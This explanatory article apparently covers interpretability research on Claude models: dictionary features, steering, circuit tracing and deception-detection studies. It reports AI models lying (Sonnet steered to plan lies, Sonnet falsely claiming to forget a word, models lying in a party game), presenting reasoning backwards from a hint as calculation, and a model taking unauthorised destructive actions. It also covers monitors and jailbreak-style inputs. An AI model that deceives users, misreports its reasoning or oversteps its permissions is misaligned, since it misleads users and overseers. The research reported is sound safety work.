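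The team also looked at each known feature's nearest neighbours, the features whose directions form the smallest angles with its own. Neighbours tend to have related meanings. For example, the team found features for balancing trade-offs, opposing legal principles, reluctance and guilt near a feature for inner conflict.

None of these methods measures a feature's influence on the output. Attribution ranks features by an estimate of that influence. Suppose that Sonnet is choosing between two next tokens, $A$ and $B$, to which it gives scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

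$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x(\ell_A - \ell_B)$ shows how $A$'s lead over $B$ changes with small changes in the activations. Its dot product with the feature's direction $d_i$, multiplied by the feature's strength $f_i(x)$, estimates how much of that lead would vanish if the feature were zero. The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear. Ablation sets the feature to zero and gives the true effect, but it requires a separate run for every feature at every position.

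A feature can strongly influence a model's output without being among the most active. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and compared its scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, but the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the effect of ablation had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation strength. The team called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method found features that merely reflected the input or the output. Still, the example shows that monitoring only a model's most active features could miss some that influence its output.

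### What the search found

The paper groups its safety-relevant features into six broad categories. The effects in the table come from individual demonstrations, and the multiples are relative to the highest strength the team had observed for each feature.

| Category | Examples of features | A reported effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security flaws, bugs, backdoors | Sonnet wrote a program with a memory error (unsafe-code feature at 5 times its maximum) |
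| Bias | Hatred and slurs, awareness of gender bias in professions | Sonnet completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns only (gender-bias feature at 5 times) |
| Sycophancy | Flattering praise, sarcastic praise, expressions of empathy | Sonnet flattered a user who had made a false claim (praise feature at 5 times) |
| Deception and power-seeking | Secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time, sudden betrayal | Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user (secrecy feature at 5 times) |
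| Dangerous or criminal content | Biological weapons, scam emails | Sonnet complied with a harmful request that it normally refuses (scam-email feature at 10 times) |
| The model's picture of itself | Assistants in dialogue, chatbots, robots, ghosts | Sonnet described itself as a person (assistant feature at minus 2 times) |

An appendix lists about 90 features that may be relevant to safety, most with descriptions written by Claude. The groupings are loose. The deception and social manipulation group includes a feature for people fooling others, but also one for text that expresses an opinion and another for relating to someone else's experience.

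Some of the features also have names that sound more specific to AI than the evidence for them. "Treacherous turn" is an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. The feature with that name activates most strongly on texts about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition, a platform that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The feature for biding one's time activates on film dialogue about revenge. Both features may well respond to the general ideas they are named after, including when an AI is involved, but the examples are about people and companies.

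To study how Sonnet represents itself, Templeton and colleagues asked it questions such as how it felt and what was going on in its head, then discarded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, spirits, entrapment, and artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They urged caution in interpreting these results, because a model might use a feature for dangerous AI to produce a statement that its developers trained it to be harmless, or a feature for emotions to produce a statement that it has no emotions.

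### How clamping works

Clamping means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. The team replaced the feature's natural strength $f_i(x)$ with a fixed value $c$, rebuilt the activations with that change, and added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error. The result simplifies to

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The later layers then use $x'$ instead of $x$. If a feature has a maximum strength of 8, clamping it to 5 times its maximum sets $c$ to 40. Where the feature would otherwise be inactive, this adds 40 times its direction to the residual stream. The team clamped features at every token position.

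Clamping adds the dictionary's original reconstruction error back into the model's activations, so gaps in the reconstruction don't affect the result. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also makes successful steering weak evidence of how complete the dictionary is, since one good direction would be enough to steer the model.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their natural range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features normally activate together, while the experiments changed only one at a time. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation. Negative values, which the encoder never produces, push the model's activations in the opposite direction. At extremes like 100 times the maximum, the output usually degenerated into nonsense, such as a single token repeated endlessly.

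### Three steering experiments

The code-error experiment is the most informative because the researchers changed the feature's activation in both directions. They gave Sonnet a correct Python session that defines a function for adding two numbers and calls it with 1 and 2. When they set the feature to 3 times its maximum activation, Sonnet continued the session with a false error message that Python cannot add two integers.

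The researchers then misspelled a variable in the function, so running it would produce an error. Sonnet normally predicted that error. With the feature set to minus 5 times its maximum, Sonnet gave the answer 3, as if the code were correct. When the researchers added the symbol that marks a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling fixed.

A sceptic could explain part of this by supposing that the feature only makes the wording of error messages more or less likely. With that wording suppressed, the sum might be the next most likely continuation. The corrected function is harder to explain this way, because Sonnet had to put the right variable name in the right place. But Templeton and colleagues warned that the rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt. They also suspected that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error, so this one is probably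 not its only way of detecting bugs.

A related feature activates on functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. The team clamped it to 5 times its maximum activation and asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. As with the code errors, the steering changed how Sonnet handled a specific computation, which is stronger evidence than a change of subject or tone would be.

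To test a sycophantic-praise feature, the researchers told Sonnet that they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that this was an old and well-known idiom. When they set the feature to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet accepted the claim, called the saying brilliant and praised the user as an "unmatched genius". In ordinary text, the feature activates most strongly on extravagant compliments, so its effect closely matched its description.

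However, Sonnet flattered the user only after the researchers intervened. A test closer to practical use would be to lower the sycophancy feature in conversations where a model already flatters people and see whether its answers become more accurate. Anthropic similarly said in its announcement of the research that the feature's presence means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

The third experiment began with a falsehood that Sonnet produced without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word. A transformer cannot erase a word that is still in its context, but Sonnet reliably claimed to have done so. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the response. When they clamped it to twice its maximum before the final response, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a different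 feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

This experiment is the closest the paper comes to using a feature to correct deception. But it involves a single prompt, and the researchers chose the conflict feature after seeing which features were active. In ordinary text, that feature also activates on people torn over a business decision or a legal dispute, so it would be a poor way to detect dishonesty. The original answer also may not have been deceptive in the sense that matters, since playing along with an impossible request is different from misleading someone to gain an advantage. The experiment doesn't show that the two work the same way inside the model.

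The best-known demonstration, a much less serious one, came in May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of Sonnet online for 24 hours with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

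Adding a single direction to the residual stream made the model bring up the bridge in answers to all sorts of unrelated questions. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, which fairly describes the change itself but not its effect on the model's behaviour.

### The October 2024 evaluation

In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues warned that the dictionary might divide concepts up in a misleading way, or that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but five months later a larger set of measurements provided evidence of the second.

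Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. To see whether steering damaged general ability, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions on biomedical research. They measured nine forms of social bias with BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA), and used multiple-choice questions written by a language model to measure how answers on abortion and immigration changed. They sampled ten answers to each question.

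The follow-up study varied the steering factor from minus 20 to 20. For all 29 features, steering had relatively little effect on general ability between minus 5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The study refers readers to the original paper for its steering procedure, so the units are presumably the same. If so, the original paper's code-error, sycophancy and forgetting experiments all stayed within the usable range. Some of its more dramatic results did not, including the Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email demonstrations, which both used 10 times the feature's maximum activation.

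Within the usable range, many features had the expected effect. Raising the factor from -5 to 5 for a feature representing opposition to abortion increased the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, while the same change for a feature representing left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 percent. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17 percent and the disability-bias score by 7 percent, and left accuracy on BBQ roughly unchanged. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias in all nine categories, but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

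Other results would have been hard to guess from the labels. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10 percent and the age-bias score by 13 percent, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the feature may make the model emphasise gender, which the gender-bias benchmark counts as bias. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent.

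Anthropic's explanation is that the team chose features by the contexts that activate them, and a feature's effect on the output may not match those contexts. The experiment covered only 29 of millions of features, relied on multiple-choice questions, and steered the model while it processed the user's question as well as while it answered. These limits leave the size of the side effects uncertain, but the results still count against the assumption that a feature's label is enough to predict what steering will do.

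In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had a similar mix of intended and unintended effects to steering on the abortion and immigration questions. It was therefore unclear whether steering offered much that a well-chosen instruction would not, even though in most of the original paper's comparisons, features had steered Sonnet better than directions built from one or two examples.

### From a concept to the model's conduct

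A feature that activates on text about deception does not necessarily activate when the model deceives someone, because a language model also has to represent deception to summarise a spy novel, explain a fraud case or warn a user about a scam. Templeton and colleagues made this point, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They expected to find such features in any model trained on varied text, since that text would include many stories of betrayal and flattery.

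A harm-related feature can be active when the model is behaving well. In one example from the paper, Sonnet refused to help make an illegal drug, and the feature with the highest attribution for the refusal was a general one for harmful subjects, including drugs, violence and abuse. A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of misconduct would have flagged the refusal.

The rate of such false alarms matters because honest discussion of deception is probably much more common than deception by the model. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 50 honestly discuss deception and the model deceives the user in one. A feature that activates in all 51 would catch the one real case, but about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. A feature could also miss real deception, activating on stories about liars but not when the model lies.

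Some features, such as the one for security flaws, respond to instances of a concept as well as discussions of it. This suggested to Templeton and colleagues that training a dictionary on abstract discussion of a danger might be enough to catch real cases. But a security flaw is visible in the code the model is reading, whereas a lie can look exactly like a true statement. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and a feature could respond to every description of lying without tracking how the model's own answers relate to its beliefs.

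The steering experiments show that amplifying the secrecy feature makes Sonnet plan to lie, but they cannot show whether the feature is involved when Sonnet lies without steering. Templeton and colleagues accordingly stated that their work did not show that any feature was "actually useful for safety", only that many were plausibly useful. They next wanted to know when the features activate, for instance whether they do so when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, or when developers have deliberately trained it to misbehave.

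### Tests on newer models

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested the inference on models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the fascist side. Each model received a made-up record of a game in progress, in which it held that role and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

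In one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, the researchers looked at features from published dictionaries whose automatic labels mentioned deception or falsehood. Most stayed inactive while the model lied, and only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. In Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, they turned deception-related features all the way down and all the way up, and the model kept lying either way. The method evidently worked, because suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. Across the study, they tried more than 100 deception-related features without preventing the lies.

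DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played the game only a few times. Players also win this kind of game by lying, so a model may represent its lies as playing a part rather than as deception. The labels might be wrong even if the dictionary contains features that track lying. But anyone using the dictionary to monitor a model would have to rely on those labels, so wrong labels would be nearly as serious a problem as missing features.

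The same researchers had better results when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and found that overall patterns of feature activity separated the prompts that led to an illegal trade from those that led to a refusal. However, the features that best separated them in the smaller model had labels for topics and formats, such as securities regulation, financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data. The separation could therefore partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording, and those differences would not help to detect dishonesty elsewhere.

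*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also looked at patterns across many features, training classifiers to detect several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did about as well as, or slightly worse than, those that used the model's raw activations, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. This suggests that the dictionary keeps most of the information about deception in the activations. Together with the party game results, it also suggests that this information may be spread over many features, most of which nobody would have picked out by name.

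The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which began including interpretability tools in its published model assessments in 2025 with the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. In April 2026, Anthropic described large-scale monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Earlier versions of that model had taken reckless and unauthorised actions, such as shutting down more computing jobs than a user had asked it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company's tools revealed features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion in such episodes. The model was pursuing tasks that users had set, and nobody had told it to play a liar.

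*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods behind these findings, describes software that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. The search found strategic manipulation, bypassing of security measures, and rule-breaking accompanied by features for guilt. Some features of this kind therefore activate during real misconduct in a recent model. But a search that starts from high activations misses misconduct that does not strongly activate the features, so it cannot show what share of misconduct they detect.

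The same summary reports that steering the model towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. Few people would have predicted this from the labels, so a developer relying on them could have made the model more dangerous while trying to make it safer.

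## Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary for a single layer lists the concepts active there but doesn't show what activated them or what later layers do with them. In the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the Lakers feature had helped activate the California one, because their dictionary covered only one of the many layers involved in the computation.

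In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing these connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, mostly with examples from an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The Haiku cases that surprised the researchers are the most relevant to the criticism about toy tasks.

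### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder's features describe a model's activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another.

Training a separate transcoder for each layer creates a new difficulty, because a model often strengthens the same concept in layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues used separate transcoders to trace how a model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If the transcoder for one of those layers lacked the feature, the chain would break and researchers could not trace it back further.

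They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. In the Copenhagen example, features that read from the first layer replaced the long chain, and the average path from prompt to answer shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

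The shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. The separate transcoders had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and the merged version hides this. If these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right answer through different steps than the model does.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. Its training data included text from Haiku's fine-tuning, while the Sonnet dictionaries were trained without such text. It left 21.7 percent of the MLP outputs unreconstructed, with about 235 features active per token. As with the autoencoders, the larger model was harder to describe. A transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, left only 11.5 percent unreconstructed, with 88 features active per token.

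It also took more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI. One for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with more features and more training text, would take about 3,844 hours.

### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder's features and called the result a replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's 50 percent of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The 50 percent figure is for the 18-layer model, and agreement may well be lower for Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error.

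A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add these gaps back as error terms. They also hold constant the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, and the factors that keep activations to a standard scale.

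The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the error terms would make up the difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. Whether the features explain the output depends on how much of the influence passes through them and what happens when researchers change them.

### Building an attribution graph

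With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of each feature on a later one is linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly. They draw the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

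$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the effect of all the direct routes between the two, including those through attention heads. Suppose that a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2 to that feature's input. Adding up all the incoming connections gives the total input, and the feature activates if the total exceeds its threshold.

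Even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues convert the connections into a matrix $N$, in which each entry is one source's share of a target's total input, ignoring signs. They then add up paths of every length:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

$N^2$ covers the two-step paths, $N^3$ the three-step paths and so on. The nodes with the greatest total influence on the output stay in the graph. Removing the others typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained share of behaviour by 20 percent.

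The remaining graph can have hundreds of nodes, so a researcher reads and labels the features, then groups those with similar roles. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce every kind of group it needed. Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained reader could spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it took more time. This is far less work than Cammarata put into one curve detector, but it still takes an expert an hour or more per prompt.

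### Checking a graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing or injecting groups of features in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. If a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, then suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the experiment relies on the same fixed weights as the graph. The informative results are the effects on C and on the model's answer. The team also tried interventions over different ranges of layers and generally reported the range with the largest effect. It usually had to push features below zero before the answer changed.

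Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. In another test, they perturbed the 18-layer model and its corrected replacement in the same way. The resulting changes in the two were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over many layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

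### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could produce this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. That group and the Texas features then activate "say Austin" features. Alongside this two-step route, the graph has a direct connection from Dallas to the answer.

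The team then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku output an answer that wasn't a capital.

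To test the middle step, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Haiku then output "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. Similar swaps with places that are not US states needed stronger activation, possibly because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

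This is a causal explanation of a production model's answer, and it passed a demanding test. But anyone could have written down the two steps in advance, so it does little to address the criticism about toy tasks.

### Planning a rhyme

The rhyming example is better evidence on that charge because the researchers guessed wrong. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, choosing a suitable rhyme only when it reached the last word.

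The graph led back to the line-break token, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the final word and influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In a related test, they suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break, which is good evidence that Haiku selects the word there.

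They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. This shows that the mechanism operates in more than one couplet. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

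Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the sum at about 92, and another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. This result doesn't prove that Haiku follows that exact procedure, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warned against overinterpreting these numbers.

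The feature for adding 6 and 9 also activates outside arithmetic problems, where someone studying only sums would not have thought to look. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the 6 in the volume number to the 9 at the end of the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

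Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, since the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when each feature activated. This exposed errors in the labels the researchers had given features based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, probably contain similar mistakes that are harder to find.

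### Why Haiku invents an answer

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of the name. The graph suggests that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that represent a conversation with an assistant activate "can't answer" features on almost any question, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress those "can't answer" features. Michael Jordan's name activates the suppressing features, but Michael Batkin's does not.

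The team tested this by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical".

Lindsey and colleagues then used the circuit to explain an error that Haiku makes without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing them made Haiku decline to answer. The circuit seems to respond to familiarity with the person, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

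The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the circuit suggests it should have. Many of the effects also required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Written reasoning that does not match

After Haiku added 36 and 59, the researchers asked it how it got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graph showed no such method. Haiku learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add through separate adjustments during training, so its description need not match how it adds.

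In a more worrying case, the researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. They told it they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that Haiku got the 0.8 by working backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5, though it presented its steps as a calculation.

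Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. The team also predicted that different hints would produce different intermediate steps, which anyone could test without looking inside the model. The prediction held, and Haiku consistently ended at the suggested answer. When the team repeated the test with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, the model reached the correct answer whatever the hint.

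Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. The case shows that the method can confirm a suspicion about a model's reasoning, but not that it would uncover a problem nobody suspected. They also did not find out why Haiku used the hint, since that depends on how its attention heads determined which tokens to attend to.

### What was new at this scale

Much of this had precedents in earlier research, which Lindsey and colleagues discuss at length.

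| Finding in Haiku | Earlier evidence | What the Haiku study added |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Several groups had found it, though not on every prompt | The features for the middle step, and a swap that changes the answer |
| Addition by parallel shortcuts | Nikankin and colleagues had described a "bag of heuristics" in models' neurons | How the shortcuts combine, and their use outside arithmetic |
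| Recognising familiar names | Ferrando and colleagues had found such features and steered models with them | The default of declining to answer, which these features suppress |
| Planning a rhyme | A chess network represented future moves, but a study of small language models found no planning | Several candidate words before the line begins, with effects on the words in between |
| Concepts shared across languages | Many studies had found shared features | More sharing in Haiku than in a smaller model |

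Only planning and the degree of sharing across languages seem to have depended on the model's size. The researchers measured sharing by translating paragraphs and dividing the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. Haiku's overlap exceeded the smaller model's by the most for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. A comparison of two models can't establish how sharing changes with size.

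The addition results, by contrast, support the universality that small-model research relies on, at least for two models that the same company trained and examined with the same method. Ameisen and colleagues found families of features in the 18-layer model that were similar to Haiku's, though less precise, and that model got 98.6 percent of the sums right compared with Haiku's 100 percent. Studying only the small model would have given roughly the right idea of how the large one adds.

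### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, partly because of several limits of the method.

The most serious limitation is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism. Earlier methods could explain this behaviour in two-layer transformers, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their result might count as a regression.

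Fixing attention can also make a test misleading. In one case study, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of a phrase, and Haiku began to comply before refusing at the start of its next sentence. The researchers set the features for a new sentence to zero. With attention fixed, Haiku mostly still refused, but more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The fixed-attention test alone would suggest that those features affect the wording of the refusal, when they help determine whether Haiku refuses.

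The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. To explain why Haiku invented a paper by Karpathy, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Researchers have to suspect what is missing before they can choose such a comparison, so some of the guesswork the method was supposed to avoid remains.

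Sometimes the error terms hide almost all of the model's computation. When a user asked in scrambled text for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to use them.

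Finding a circuit that holds across prompts is also hard. A transcoder provides weights between features that are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by accounting for how often features are active at the same time. This made more connections interpretable, but it can hide cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating. They had more success with addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that activate on sums.

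Features that are too specific add to the difficulty. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. Two prompts might therefore use the same mechanism through different features, and a researcher comparing their graphs could miss it.

Circuits are harder to trace and interpret on long prompts, because the number of nodes and connections grows with the text. The researchers can save computation by tracing only the most influential nodes, but someone still has to interpret them. Each graph also covers the choice of only one token, so explaining an answer of several hundred words would take hundreds of graphs, or a good reason to think that one token was decisive.

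### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem of attention. A head decides how much to take from an earlier token by computing a score from the activations at the current position, $x_q$, and at the earlier one, $x_k$. If dictionaries break both into features, the score breaks into pairs:

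$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{remaining terms}$$

Each pair of features raises or lowers the attention score through the head's matrix $W_{QK}$, and the remaining terms come from the reconstruction error and a constant. For this work, the team used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder. This let them identify which heads carried each connection, but the connections through MLPs were no longer exactly linear.

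In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers kept these heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Wang and colleagues had seen the same kind of compensation in GPT-2 small.

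Kamath and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions, on which the Chinchilla study had made partial progress in 2023. When Haiku answered a question about the year the Second World War ended, features for a correct answer were active on "1945", and the heads that copied the letter B attended to those features. Suppressing the features on "1945" and adding them to a wrong option shifted Haiku's choice. This explains how Haiku finds the letter once it has recognised the right answer.

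The method explains the score for each token, but attention depends on how that score compares with the other tokens' scores. Researchers still have to investigate by hand why a head did not attend to the other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead finds a few interpretable components in the space where a head compares tokens, and calculates how much of each score those components leave unexplained.

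### Features that lie on a curve

Circuit tracing assumes that a model's concepts are separate directions, each active to a varying degree. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a task that fits this assumption poorly. In text with fixed-width lines, Haiku can predict where the next line break belongs, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains.

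Haiku represents the count along a curve in its activations. Individual features cover stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Haiku adds up the lengths of tokens to find its position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to help predict the break.

An attribution graph would show this as many separate features, each for a different range of counts. That description is accurate but leaves out the simpler fact that the features all represent one quantity. Some features that seem too narrow elsewhere may also be pieces of a larger structure. If so, training bigger dictionaries would only split that structure into smaller pieces.

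*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same structure in open models. Autoencoder features again captured fine differences in position, but automatically written labels often failed to describe what those features did. Model size alone did not determine how well a model could predict line breaks, so a larger model is not always a better place to look for a mechanism.

### The "workspace" paper

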